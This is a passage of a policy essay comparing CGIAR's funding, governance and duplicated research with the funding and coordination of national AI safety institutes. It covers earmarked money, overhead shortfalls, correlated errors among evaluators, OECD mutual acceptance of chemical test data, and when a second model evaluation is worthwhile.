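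The hub still has powers over the centres. Centres must comply with the Board's resolutions and with CGIAR's common policies. If one refuses, the Board must first discuss a remedy with the centre's board. It can then withhold pooled money, recommend that the Council exclude the centre from future funding, or begin the process of ending its recognition. But a centre that loses its recognition can stay open, with its staff, its board and whatever money it can raise elsewhere.

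The Board's members also have divided loyalties, much as the common board's members did. A centre's chair must act for CGIAR as a whole at Board meetings and for the centre at the centre's own meetings. Chairs may hesitate to support strong measures against another centre if their own could later face the same treatment. The paper accompanying the amendments (CGIAR, 2026) left several difficult questions for the new Board to settle, including the governing bodies' exact mandates and who is accountable to whom.

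### Why adding is easier than closing

A joint programme needs only a funder and a few willing centres, and a centre that dislikes it can usually stay out. But a merger needs the consent of the organisations that would lose their boards and directors, and their host governments and long-standing donors may also object. If each of these groups can block a merger, a hub will find it much easier to add programmes than to close or merge members, even when everyone agrees there are too many organisations.

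Control of budgets or appointments can make coordination easier, but only if it is strong enough. Donors closed ISNAR by cutting off its funding, although its board still had to agree to the closure. One CGIAR's common board had enough votes to merge centres but did not control their funding, and its members had a legal duty to each centre they might have wanted to merge. If a centre gets 30% of its income through the hub, it can refuse a merger and still keep the other 70%.

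## What happens when funders choose the projects?

Most of the other 70% comes from funders who choose the projects they pay for. In CGIAR's first decade, by contrast, about three-quarters of the money was core funding.

The share of contributions that funders restricted to particular uses rose from 36% in 1992 to 57% in 2001, according to the World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* (2003), a summary of a review by the Bank's own evaluators. Total contributions fell by 1.8% a year after inflation over the same period. These figures imply that restricted money grew by about a third in real terms while unrestricted money fell by more than 40%.

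The World Bank strengthened the trend in the mid-1990s, when it stopped filling funding gaps and adopted a matching system that divided its money in proportion to other donors' contributions. Suppose other donors gave $6 million to a popular project and $2 million to gene banks that needed $5 million, and the Bank had $3 million to give. The gene banks would have received all $3 million under the old policy, but only $750,000 under matching, with the other $2.25 million going to the popular project.

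CGIAR also widened its official research agenda to include projects that donors wanted but its expert committee, TAC, considered less important. By 2003, according to the World Bank evaluators, donors' preferences had largely replaced TAC's advice as the basis for dividing the money. CGIAR's gene banks, which held 600,000 samples of seeds and plants for anyone to use, were short of money.

### The three windows

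The common fund that CGIAR's donors set up after 2008 has three "windows", which differ in how much the funder decides. Funders can also bypass the fund and make a bilateral grant directly to a centre. The revenue figures in this table come from CGIAR's financial report for 2023, which covers 12 centres and the hub:

| Channel | What the funder chooses | Who decides how to use the money | Revenue in 2023 |
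|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | CGIAR as a whole | The System Council, once the Board agrees | $302 million (35%) |
| Window 2 | A joint programme, or sometimes part of one | The programme's managers | Closed in 2023 |
| Window 3 | A project that fits CGIAR's priorities | The funder, with the centre and other partners | $208 million (24%) |
| Bilateral grant | A project at a centre, outside the fund | The funder and the centre | $320 million (37%) |

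The remaining 5% was other income. The One CGIAR reform had closed Window 2 and moved its money into Window 1, but funders could still designate Window 1 contributions for particular programmes, and in 2023 they did so with roughly half of the money. Window 2 reopened in 2025, and almost all the money in Window 1 is now untied.

A government could contribute to the common fund and still pick its own project, so the fund's overall size is a poor guide to how much money the funders have pooled. CGIAR reported that 59% of its 2023 revenue came through the fund, but about two-fifths of this was Window 3 money for projects that funders had defined. CGIAR (2016) found that Window 3 had grown from 16% of the fund in 2011 to 55% in 2015.

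The Council can set priorities only for Window 1 money. For 2026, CGIAR (2025) first set aside an agreed sum for the gene banks and the minimum that three supporting programmes needed to function. It divided the rest among the other programmes according to how much each was likely to contribute to CGIAR's goals by 2040. Window 2 money was "not available for prioritization" because the funders had already assigned it.

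### Was pooled money only a quarter of the total?

Wijnand van Ijssel estimated in *What's next for CGIAR?*, around 2020, that only about 25% of CGIAR's funding was pooled. The rest, he wrote, was spread over 2,500 projects that funders had agreed with individual centres.

The first figure is about right. CGIAR's later accounts put contributions to Windows 1 and 2 at $196 million in 2019, which is 23% of the roughly $850 million that van Ijssel gave as the centres' combined budget. He gave no source for the 2,500 projects, and the number is plausible but unconfirmed. It implies an average of about $260,000 a year per project, and CGIAR's *Five point plan on funding modalities* (2018) proposed reducing the number of projects worth less than $200,000.

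The shares for different years do not all measure the same thing, but the long decline is clear:

| Period | Share of funding | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Until the early 1980s | About 75% | Unrestricted money |
| 1992 | 64% | Unrestricted money |
| 2001 | 43% | Unrestricted money |
| 2019 | About 23% | Windows 1 and 2 |
| 2023 | 35% | Windows 1 and 2 |
| 2026 (budget) | At most about 29% | Windows 1 and 2 |

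The last figure is an estimate. CGIAR charges funders 2% towards the hub's costs, and in its 2026 budget it expected to collect $9.7 million this way from Window 3 and bilateral grants. Those grants must therefore come to at least $485 million, and probably more, because some are exempt from the charge. CGIAR also expected $202 million in new money for Windows 1 and 2, of which only $104 million was untied, so untied money was at most about 15% of the total.

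Even Window 1 money differs from the core funding of the 1970s, when a donor gave money to a centre and its director could use it to repair a laboratory or start a new line of research. CGIAR now allocates the pooled money to joint programmes and tells each centre how much to expect from each one. Pooling gives the hub more control over priorities but does not necessarily give a centre a secure budget of its own.

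### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United States, one of CGIAR's founding donors, formally withdrew from its governance while cutting foreign aid. According to *Meeting Summary 22nd System Council Meeting* (2025), CGIAR's fundraising director warned that budgets would fall that year and probably fall further in 2026.

The pooled budget was $383 million in 2024, according to CGIAR's *Annex 2 budget 2024* (2024). CGIAR budgeted $344 million for 2025 but spent an estimated $264 million, and it budgeted $221 million for 2026. The hub's own budget, excluding projects funded by bilateral grants, fell from $55 million to $40 million.

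The outlook then improved a little. *2025–30 Science & Innovation Portfolio* (Milach and Sundstrom, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the joint programmes could expect $229 million for the year instead of $177 million. This was still well below the $289 million that CGIAR had anticipated for them at the start of 2025. Of the extra $52 million, $46 million was for programmes that the funders had chosen. The programmes' pooled funding now consisted of $139 million in earmarked Window 2 money and $90 million in untied Window 1 money.

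The recovery was therefore very uneven. The programme for sharing skills with partners was due to receive more than three times as much as in 2025, while the programme on sustainable farming faced a 26% cut. The hub could not even this out by moving untied money away from the programmes that funders favoured, because under CGIAR's rules, unexpected earmarked money does not reduce a programme's share of Window 1. For example, the crop-breeding programme's expected Window 2 money doubled from $13 million to $26 million, and the programme still kept its $9 million from Window 1.

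There is a reasonable argument for this rule, since a funder would have little reason to support breeding if the hub then took the same amount away from breeding. But the rule also lets funders' choices change how much each programme receives in total. CGIAR treats the gene banks differently. Milach and Sundstrom show that when the gene banks' expected earmarked money fell by $1.6 million, Window 1 replaced the full amount. The World Bank used to fill gaps in much the same way for the whole system.

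The cuts also strained individual centres. ICARDA, which studies farming in dry areas, received $10.2 million in pooled funding in 2025, down from $14 million. It signed bilateral agreements worth $40.6 million to help make up the difference, but could use only $33.4 million because of logistical problems. Two centres that operate as an alliance, Bioversity and CIAT, took in $177 million and spent $188 million, according to Alliance Bioversity International - CIAT's *Finances*. Their remaining reserves would have lasted about 86 days.

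Pooled money had proved unreliable before. CGIAR found that between 2011 and 2014, Windows 1 and 2 fell 35% short of the planned budget, while Window 3 and bilateral grants brought in 3% more than required. MOPAN (2019), a group of donor governments that assesses international organisations, reported that Windows 1 and 2 fell by 24% between 2016 and 2017, while bilateral grants rose by 4%. One likely reason is that pooled money is easier to cut. A government that ends a bilateral grant has to cancel a particular project, often with a local partner who will complain, but a smaller payment into a pool doesn't obviously harm any particular project or partner.

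### How projects use up core funding

Earmarked grants can also use up some of a centre's existing core funding. Every project has overhead, which is its share of common costs such as buildings, accounting and security. If a funder pays less than this share, the centre has to cover the rest.

Suppose projects need overhead equal to 20% of their direct costs, but funders pay only 10%. The table compares a centre with plenty of core funding and one that depends mostly on projects:

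| | More core funding | More project funding |
|---|---|---|
| Core funding | 40 | 10 |
| Direct costs of projects | 60 | 90 |
| Overhead the projects need | 12 | 18 |
| Overhead the funders pay | 6 | 9 |
| Shortfall paid from core funding | 6 | 9 |
| Core funding left | 34 | 1 |

The second centre has 50% more project work but almost nothing left to spend on its own priorities. If it won another 10 units of project work on the same terms, the shortfall would use up its last unit of core funding, and any further grant would put it into deficit. The centre would still look successful from outside because its total income would be growing.

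The assumed 20% is close to CGIAR's actual overhead rate. According to CGIAR, indirect costs averaged 16.8% of the centres' total costs in 2023, which is about 20% of direct costs. Some funders pay less. In 2024, a CGIAR working group on funding noted that the Gates Foundation capped overhead at 15%. If the cap applies to direct costs, a project with $1 million in direct costs would need about $200,000 for overhead and receive at most $150,000. The centre would in effect give the project a subsidy of about $50,000 that would not appear in the grant agreement.

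CGIAR has tried to end this subsidy. Its 2018 plan asked funders to pay at least the minimum overhead that centres requested. According to CGIAR's *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2) Final Report*, centres had adopted full cost recovery by late 2025, "though donor policy challenges persist". The shortfall may therefore be smaller now than in the example, but CGIAR has not eliminated it.

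Separate grants also create more administrative work, since each funder may want its own budget, reports and evaluation. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023), Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg compared World Bank projects that had varying amounts of earmarked funding. Projects with more of it tended to perform worse and cost more to supervise. They attribute this to funders' extra reporting requirements, which are meant to improve accountability but take up staff time that could have gone into the project.

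The study was not an experiment, and funders may earmark money for projects that are difficult anyway, such as work in unstable countries. Development projects are also quite different from breeding programmes or AI evaluations. Still, the study makes it harder to assume that closer control by funders produces better work.

### The funders' case

Funders have two main arguments for earmarking. It lets them account for their spending, and it brings in money that would not otherwise come.

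An aid minister has to explain to parliament what the money achieved, and a drought-resistant maize variety in Kenya is easier to point to than a share of a global research budget. Funders also have reason to doubt that a federation of 15 centres can supervise itself. In 2025, some were withholding money until CGIAR had fully working systems for audit, risk and ethics, according to the CGIAR meeting summary. In CGIAR's *Inception Report*, a working group on funding agreed that better reporting and compliance were essential to donors' confidence.

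But a funder can demand proper audits without choosing the research. It can withhold money until the auditors are in place, which is a condition on how an organisation runs itself, and funders can attach the same condition to pooled money. The need for accountability therefore justifies some conditions on funding, but not necessarily a separate project for each funder.

The argument about extra money is stronger. The World Bank evaluators criticized earmarking but accepted that it had broadened CGIAR's political support. Some funders also have legal or institutional reasons to avoid pooled funds. CGIAR reported that the European Commission could not contribute to trust funds managed by the World Bank until 2023. In 2024 Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave CGIAR $10 million for a project on AI and agricultural data. As a technology company's charity, it might well have given nothing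 to a general fund for crop research.

Still, not all earmarked money is additional. In the 1990s, restricted contributions to CGIAR grew but did not make up for the core funding it lost, so total funding fell in real terms. The total might have fallen further without earmarking, and some donors may have moved money they were already giving into their own projects. The totals cannot show how often each happened.

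The Bank's executive directors suggested a compromise in their response to the review. They wanted donors to restrict less of their money, but distinguished between tying it to a project and asking that it go to a broad priority such as Africa. A donor who sets a broad priority can tell voters what the money is for while scientists still choose the research.

### Who pays for AI institutes?

An AI safety institute usually gets most of its money from one government, as a general budget rather than a series of project grants. CFG's 2024 survey is now dated, but it shows how differently governments set up this funding:

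| Institute | Funding | Length of commitment | Parent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Over £100 million initially | Annual funding kept at the 2024/25 level until 2030 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| US | $10 million for 2024/25 | One year at a time | NIST |
| Canada | 50 million Canadian dollars | Five years | Not listed |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up, moved from existing budgets | Likely to be stable, but amount unknown | The European Commission's digital department |
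| Singapore | 50 million Singapore dollars to set up, in 2022 | Unknown | Infocomm Media Development Authority |

CFG could not establish clear figures for Japan or France.

A general budget from a ministry resembles the core funding that CGIAR's centres have largely lost. It can pay for permanent staff and for the upkeep of a cyber range between tests. But most of these institutes depend on a single ministry or agency, and could lose nearly all their funding if it withdrew. When the United States withdrew from CGIAR, by contrast, other governments continued to pay, and pooled spending in 2025 was about a quarter below budget.

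The length of the commitment also affects what an institute can attempt. With funding promised until 2030, the British institute could hire people in 2024 for research that would take several years. The American institute could not be sure of its budget beyond the following year, because Congress had to renew it. Later governments may not keep a promise of funding until 2030, and a ministry can change an institute's priorities without cutting its budget.

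The overhead problem could return in national networks that rely on existing laboratories. Suppose an AI institute asks a nuclear laboratory to check whether a model gives useful advice on radiological weapons. The institute pays for two weeks of the experts' time, but not for the secure building, the security clearances or the administrators who arrange the work. The laboratory has to cover the rest from its own budget. It may do this once as a favour, but it has good reason to give frequent requests a low priority.

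### Money and credits from AI companies

AI companies also help fund some of this work. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its backers included public bodies, charities, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, whose contribution included cloud computing credits. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in early 2026. The fund does not pay for AISI's own tests of these companies' models.

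Credits are a form of earmarked funding, because the recipient can spend them only on the giver's services. They also usually come without money for overhead. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168 in model usage. If a developer gave an institute $10,000 in credits, they would pay for about 60 such runs, but the institute would have to use its core budget to pay for the five months of work that went into the range.

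Credits of this kind could influence an institute's choices without anyone intending it. If one developer provides free credits and another charges full price, an institute with little money may run more tests on the first developer's models. Its published work would then cover some companies better than others. Developers have even more influence through their control of access to unreleased models, because an institute can't get that access with money alone.

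### Influence over topics and over findings

Funders can influence both what researchers study and what they conclude or publish. Either kind of influence is funding capture if it amounts to control, but the evidence for the two is very different.

There is good evidence that CGIAR's funders influenced what it researched. The World Bank evaluators found that between 1992 and 2001 the centres moved money from research on raising yields to research on the environment and policy, partly because of pressure from donors and their voters. The Bank's managers agreed that earmarking had diverted some work from the core programmes, but said that panels of experts had recommended more research on natural resources. This objection applies less to the 2026 figures, because CGIAR had already divided its money according to the programmes' expected contributions before earmarked money changed the balance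 between them.

The World Bank review looked at where the money went and who made the decisions, but it did not test whether donors had changed any scientific results. A donor that pays for maize breeding in Kenya has chosen the topic, but the maize may still fail in field trials.

There is little evidence on whether funders influence which subjects AI institutes study or what they find. Company contributions to the Alignment Project add money to one subject, but they do not show that companies chose it, because AISI had set up the fund for that subject. There is no good public evidence that a company's money or credits have changed an institute's findings. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders rarely see draft reports or the full terms on which companies provide access.

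One way to look for such influence would be to compare an institute's results with those of testers who receive nothing from the company whose models it tests. If the institute repeatedly rated those models as safer than the other testers did under the same conditions, it would have to explain why. This comparison requires more than one institute to test the same model.

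## When is repeated work waste, and when is it a check?

Two teams working on the same problem do not necessarily check each other's results. In the mid-1980s, several CGIAR centres were competing in Africa over the same crops. IITA, the centre in Nigeria, overlapped with CIMMYT on maize, CIAT on cassava, the International Potato Center on sweet potato, and both IRRI and the West Africa Rice Development Association (WARDA) on rice.

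The competition was hard on the national research services that worked with the centres. McCalla reports that CGIAR's chair visited eastern and southern Africa and heard small, poorly funded services complain of being besieged by one centre after another, each demanding special attention for its own crop.

Some of these services were tiny. *The CGIAR in Africa* (Eicher and Rukuni, 2003) reports that 35 African countries had only about 1,200 agricultural researchers between them, an average of 34 each. All 16 of CGIAR's centres at the time had programmes in Africa. If each centre had asked an average country in this group for one researcher's time, together they would have taken up nearly half of its research staff.

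This burden can arise even if no one repeats an experiment. Two centres might breed maize for different climates, with no wasted research, and still need the same national scientist to run their field trials. McCalla's examples show which centres worked on the same crops, but not how many experiments they duplicated. Africans did not want the centres to leave, however. Almost everyone Eicher and Rukuni consulted in Africa thought CGIAR's crop varieties had made an important contribution.

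The chair proposed that the centres deal with national services in southern Africa through a single regional organisation. The centres were hostile to the idea, and in 1986 CGIAR set up a task force, which rejected it. The task force recommended instead that the centres cooperate voluntarily through a committee of their directors. In its final report (CGIAR 1989), the task force also urged the national services to take the initiative in managing their dealings with the centres.

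The directors' committee met for a while, but the next chair was more interested in expanding CGIAR. The appeal for cooperation also hadn't changed the incentives. A centre gained from each new partner, while the partner's other work suffered. And a small service that was already short of staff could not easily coordinate more than a dozen international centres.

The complaints continued in FARA's *CGIAR and IARC Governance, Organisation and Structure* (2000), where African research organisations asked CGIAR to simplify its dealings with national services and be more selective. CGIAR set up two more task forces in 2003. They found that the centres' work in Africa was still uncoordinated and that competition for partners was overburdening the national services, according to Weltagrarbericht's *AKST*, a review of agricultural research. One proposal was to put IITA and WARDA under a single board,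 and another was to create a new organisation for eastern and southern Africa from parts of three centres. McCalla says the donors put off both until they had a plan for reorganising all of CGIAR.

### Duplication, replication and competing methods

Repeating a study adds knowledge only when it is planned as a check on the earlier result. Teams can also use different methods to answer the same question. To find out how much a model would help a criminal hacker, one institute might let the model attack a simulated company network by itself. Another might give the model to human testers and measure how much faster they work. If both find a large effect, the conclusion no longer depends on the weaknesses of one method. If the results differ, the model may be better at helping people than at working alone, or one of the tests may be faulty.

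Even a planned second test is a good check only if the second team is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first.

### What is another team's result worth?

Suppose that several teams estimate the same quantity, such as a model's success rate on a type of cyberattack. Each team's error has the same variance, *s*², and the errors of any two teams have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, the errors are uncorrelated and tend to cancel out. If *r* is 1, all the teams make the same error. The variance of the average of *n* results is:

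*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

This follows from the variance of the sum of the results, which consists of *n* variances of *s*² plus a covariance of *rs*² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of teams. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average.

The table shows what this means if each team's result has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points:

| Correlation between teams' errors | Standard deviation with four teams | Standard deviation with 20 teams | Number of uncorrelated teams that would be as good as the four |
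|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.8, four teams are barely better than one, and adding another 16 makes almost no difference. The standard deviation cannot fall below 8.9 points, however many teams take part.

Teams that share a dataset, a scorer or software are likely to repeat one another's errors. If an automated scorer counts half-finished attacks as successes, every team that uses it will report a success rate that is too high, and their agreement will make the wrong figure look more reliable. A dataset that the model saw during training can have the same effect.

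Correlation matters for yes-or-no findings too. Suppose each of two teams has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous capability. The chance that both miss it is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is 0.1 and *r* is the correlation between their errors. This is 1% if the errors are uncorrelated, but 8.2% if the correlation is 0.8, so the second team's test then reduces the risk of a miss by less than a fifth.

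Shared tools are more useful for comparing models. If one institute tests model A and another tests model B, the variance of the difference between their scores is 2*s*²(1 − *r*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the error in each score (here 10 points) and *r* is the correlation between the errors. The standard deviation of the difference is 14.1 points when the errors are uncorrelated, but only 6.3 when the correlation is 0.8. If a shared scorer rates both models too high, most of that error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. This assumes that the scorer makes similar errors on both models. Institutes therefore have good reason to use the same tools when they rank models, and different tools when they need to know how dangerous a particular model is.

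### How governments avoid repeating chemical tests

Chemical regulators have long had a way to avoid unnecessary tests. A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to give governments extensive safety data, which cost about €21.5 million to produce. If every government required its own tests, the company would have to pay for much of this work several times.

Members of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, agreed in 1981 to accept one another's data. Seven other countries now take part in this system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data. The OECD sets three conditions:

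- The laboratory must follow the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, which cover matters such as equipment, staff and records.
- A national monitoring programme must have inspected the laboratory.
- The OECD must have evaluated that monitoring programme and approved it.

If a study meets all three, the participating governments must accept its data. According to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*, decisions like the one made in 1981 are legally binding on every member that does not abstain. The Government of Canada explains that the OECD limited this duty in 1989 to countries with a monitoring authority. That made the inspections more important. Inspectors visit laboratories periodically and audit studies at random. The OECD requires records that let them check a study long after it has ended.

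Governments have to accept the data, but they still make their own assessments, so two regulators can read the same study of a pesticide and reach different decisions about its use. They can also share some of the work. Reviewing the data on a new pesticide takes a government almost two years of one person's time, and using another country's report in the standard format saves about half of that.

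The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, which uses data from 2016 to 2018, estimates the annual savings as follows:

| Source of savings | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Fewer repeated tests of new pesticides | €206.9 million |
| Fewer repeated tests of new biocides, such as disinfectants | €61.3 million |
| Less testing of new industrial chemicals | €44.7 million |
| Less testing of existing industrial chemicals | €0.8 million |
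| Common formats for companies' data and governments' reviews | €4.2 million |
| Cost of running the programme | −€8.4 million |
| Net savings | €309.5 million |

For pesticides, the OECD assumed that companies introduce 11 new products a year and sell each one in an average of 3.5 regions. It also assumed that, without the system, companies would have to repeat 35% of the tests in every region after the first. The saving is therefore 11 × €21.5 million × 35% × 2.5, or €206.9 million.

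The 35% is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from a survey of companies, which benefit from the system and had to guess what governments would do without it. If the true share were half as large, the saving on pesticides would be about €103 million. The OECD considers its figure conservative, because governments would be unlikely to accept 65% of the data from tests that used other countries' methods. But the calculation also assumes that companies would sell every product in the same regions. Some might have avoided the cost of repeated tests by staying out of smaller markets. The system clearly saves a lot of money, but €309.5 million is only a rough estimate.

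If governments all rely on a single study and it is wrong, they all start from the same error. Inspections and audits can catch a careless or dishonest laboratory, but they will not reveal a flaw in the official test method if the laboratory followed it correctly. To find that kind of flaw, someone has to use a different method.

### What should AI institutes build only once?

Institutes should share things that take a lot of work to make but are easy for others to copy and check. One example is software for running tests, such as Inspect, which AISI has released as open source. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, this gives other countries some of AISI's ability to test models without giving them any of its authority. An error in Inspect could affect every institute that uses it, but outsiders can look for errors in the code.

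Test suites are often worth sharing too. For one joint test, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes produced 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. A country that needs the Japanese prompts can use them instead of paying for another translation. Publishing a whole suite is riskier, since developers may train their models on it, deliberately or not. Institutes can reduce this risk by sharing some questions only among themselves.

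Baseline runs test a well-known model under standard settings, so a new team can use them to check that its equipment and software work. If the published success rate is 60% and the team gets 20%, it should look for a fault before testing anything else. One institute can do the original runs for everyone, provided it publishes the settings and detailed logs. The Network's July 2026 guidance, which the AI Security Institute summarises, includes advice on keeping such logs and fixing common problems.

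Accepting one another's finished results, as chemical regulators do, would be much harder. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, warns that different benchmarks can lead to different conclusions about the same model. It recommends starting with joint evaluations and only gradually exploring mutual recognition of results. A developer can also change a model or its safeguards after a test, whereas a pesticide's active ingredient stays the same.

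### Which findings need a second test?

An independent second test is most useful when a mistake would have serious consequences and the first team could easily have made one. A second test is especially worthwhile when a model fails. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's cyber range Zero Energy, but a team with better prompts or tools might have got it to succeed. A success is harder to explain away because it shows that the model can break into the network, although a fault in the range might have made the task too easy.

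The right kind of check depends on the suspected error. Suppose another institute doubts AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy on all 12 runs. It could first read the logs to see whether the model got in or exploited a fault in the scoring. Running the test another 12 times would cost about $2,000 in model usage, at the median cost of AISI's runs, and would show whether a different team gets a similar success rate. Neither check would show whether Zero Energy resembles a real company's network. To test that, the institute would need a different range, which could take months to build.

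A new range would be hard to justify for a routine model update, but it might be worthwhile if a government were about to impose expensive security rules on thousands of companies based on the result.

Institutes cannot count on developers to arrange such checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework a score of 25% for replication by outsiders. OpenAI had said it would work with outside evaluators if it decided that a model needed deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". It did not explicitly commit to having anyone repeat its evaluations.

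Developers have sometimes checked one another's models, however. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal tests on the other's public models. Because each company used its own tests, it could find problems that the other's tests had missed. But both companies build and sell models, so they may share some blind spots.

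### Do AI institutes duplicate one another's work?

The published evidence is mostly indirect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that governments increasingly run their own evaluations and often specialise in risks that match their national priorities and security expertise. Specialisation probably reduces duplication, but it also leaves fewer institutes able to check a result. If only one institute has a good biological weapons test, nobody else can easily tell whether the test is wrong.

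Some of the known overlap was deliberate. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the British and American institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model. The whole Network has also run joint tests, but these provide fewer independent checks than they have participants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members in three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while some others contributed translations or tasks. Translating prompts improves a test but does not provide a second measurement.

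There are still reasons to expect some unplanned duplication. According to CSIS, the Seoul Statement called for "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes but defined no specific mechanism for achieving them. Institutes may also keep security tests secret, so two of them could build much the same test without knowing it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) warns that organisations that plan separately for AI crises may duplicate effort and end up with incompatible procedures, though this is not evidence that institutes have wasted work on evaluations.

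Overlap with outside evaluators is similarly hard to measure. These organisations are small. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the staff of METR, one of the best known, at roughly 21 to 50, and that of Apollo Research at 15 to 20. If all ten members of the Network separately asked Apollo for help with similar tests, the requests could take up much of its staff's time, even if no two institutes ran the same test.

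## Why do research networks change their agenda?

A research network may take up a new subject because it has become more important, or because someone seems willing to pay for it. Both reasons played a part when CGIAR expanded between 1987 and 1991.

The chair who took over in 1987 found that CGIAR's funding was flat and had fallen in 1985. According to McCalla, the chair hoped that adding natural resources to the agenda, especially forestry, would give CGIAR access to the large sums then becoming available for the environment. The quickest way was to admit existing organisations, which would bring their own funding. The chair proposed ten, working on subjects including trees, fish, bananas, soils and insects. Admitting them all would have increased the number of centres from 13 to 23.

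According to CGIAR's own record, the donors wanted an expert review first, and they gave the job to TAC at a meeting in Berlin in 1988. TAC had to judge whether each subject belonged in CGIAR, and then whether the organisation working on it was good enough. But in 1989, before TAC had finished, the donors agreed in principle to add forestry and agroforestry (growing trees on farms) under pressure from the chair.

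The new subjects also had a scientific justification. According to a notice from the time, *CGIAR initiatives on sustainable agricultural development*, the forestry research aimed to slow the destruction of forests, notably in the humid tropics. TAC argued that as national research services grew stronger, CGIAR should concentrate on problems that no country would solve alone, including the management of shared forests, rivers and seas.

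Five organisations joined, covering agroforestry, forestry, irrigation, fisheries and bananas. The donors turned down the centres for soils, fertiliser and insects because they did not want centres devoted to a single discipline or farm input. They accepted a vegetable centre on TAC's advice, but its location in Taiwan was politically awkward, and its admission was later quietly vetoed.

The forestry money that European donors had promised never came, and in 1993 and 1994 the United States and Canada cut their contributions by a combined $30 million. Other donors made up much of the loss, but CGIAR's income did not keep up with inflation over the following years. CGIAR had taken on five more organisations without a lasting increase in funds.

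### How far did crop research fall?

The World Bank's evaluators measured what happened to CGIAR's spending between 1992 and 2001, after inflation. The last column of this table compounds their yearly rates over the nine years:

| Type of work | Change per year | Change over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Raising productivity | −6.5% | −45% |
| – Breeding | −5.6% | −40% |
| – Crop production methods | −9.1% | −58% |
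| – Livestock production methods | −8.9% | −57% |
| Protecting the environment | +3.1% | +32% |
| Improving policy | +3.1% | +32% |
| Conserving biodiversity | +2.7% | +27% |
| Strengthening national research services | −0.8% | −7% |
| Total contributions to CGIAR | −1.8% | −15% |

Productivity research shrank three times as much as CGIAR's income. The arrival of the new centres cannot explain all of this decline, because most had joined by 1992.

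*Estimating Historical CGIAR Research Investments* (Elven and Krishnan, 2018) provides a longer series, in which productivity research fell from 74% of CGIAR's spending in 1972–76 to 35% in 2002–06. Annual spending on it, in 2015 dollars, grew from about $141 million in 1972–76 to $343 million in 1987–91, then fell to $187 million in 2002–06, which was still a third more than in the early 1970s.

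Part of any such trend may come from changes in how spending is classified. Elven and Krishnan show this with the figures for 2001, which CGIAR published twice. The first version put 35% of spending under productivity, split about equally between breeding and production methods. The later version moved production methods into a new category, "sustainable production", together with environmental work. Counting only breeding as productivity research would then have lowered productivity's share from 35% to 18% without any change in the research. Elven and Krishnan kept the older definition for later years, so this reclassification does not explain their result.

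By 2010 CGIAR had stopped classifying its spending by research area. Extending the series to later years requires large assumptions about what each centre worked on. When an organisation stops keeping such records, its funders find it much harder to notice that its research agenda is drifting.

### Lost focus or a justified response?

The evaluators thought that CGIAR had lost focus on what an international network does better than anyone else. A centre can breed a wheat variety that farmers in twenty countries will grow. But research on managing a particular watershed depends on the local soil, climate and institutions, so its results may be of little use elsewhere, and national researchers can often do it at least as well. The evaluators also noted that there was little evidence on the effects of CGIAR's environmental research.

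They nevertheless accepted that CGIAR had been right to respond to environmental damage. The new wheat and rice had changed how people farmed, which put pressure on soils and water. They also identified some causes that had less to do with science. Breeding had become unpopular with voters in some donor countries, who associated it with pollution and inequality. In poorer countries, governments and donors had neglected the national research services, so donors asked CGIAR's centres to do local work that those services should have done.

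The World Bank's managers replied that the charge of lost focus was too sweeping. According to the World Bank's summary, they pointed out that CGIAR had widened its agenda 12 to 15 years earlier, with the full support of its funders and the countries it served. CGIAR (1991) openly described natural resources and productivity as the "twin pillars" of its research.

The managers' reply is a good defence of adding the new subjects, but a weaker defence of the decline in the old ones. "Twin pillars" does not suggest a plan to cut productivity research by almost half, and TAC had by then lost much of its influence over spending. The evaluators themselves note that donors could choose what they paid for, so the money for environmental and policy research might never have gone to breeding. If so, the new subjects did less harm to the old ones than the table suggests, though they still did not bring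 the growth that the 1987 chair had expected.

### The 2026 call for a return to productivity

In June 2026, Cary Fowler of the Food Security Leadership Council, an American advocacy group, and Shaun Coffey of the Crawford Fund, its Australian counterpart, called for CGIAR to return to its original strength. In *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026), they complain of "mission creep". CGIAR has 13 programmes and five "impact areas", which range from climate and biodiversity to gender equality and jobs. They think this breadth gives managers no basis for choosing between projects when money is short.

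They want CGIAR's single strategic objective to be "sustainable productivity growth", meaning more output from the same inputs with less harm to the environment and to people's health. CGIAR would still pursue better diets, less poverty and a healthier environment, but through farming technology, and every innovation would have to raise productivity. They argue that in developing countries, productivity gains in agriculture generally reduce poverty two to three times as effectively as gains in industry or services.

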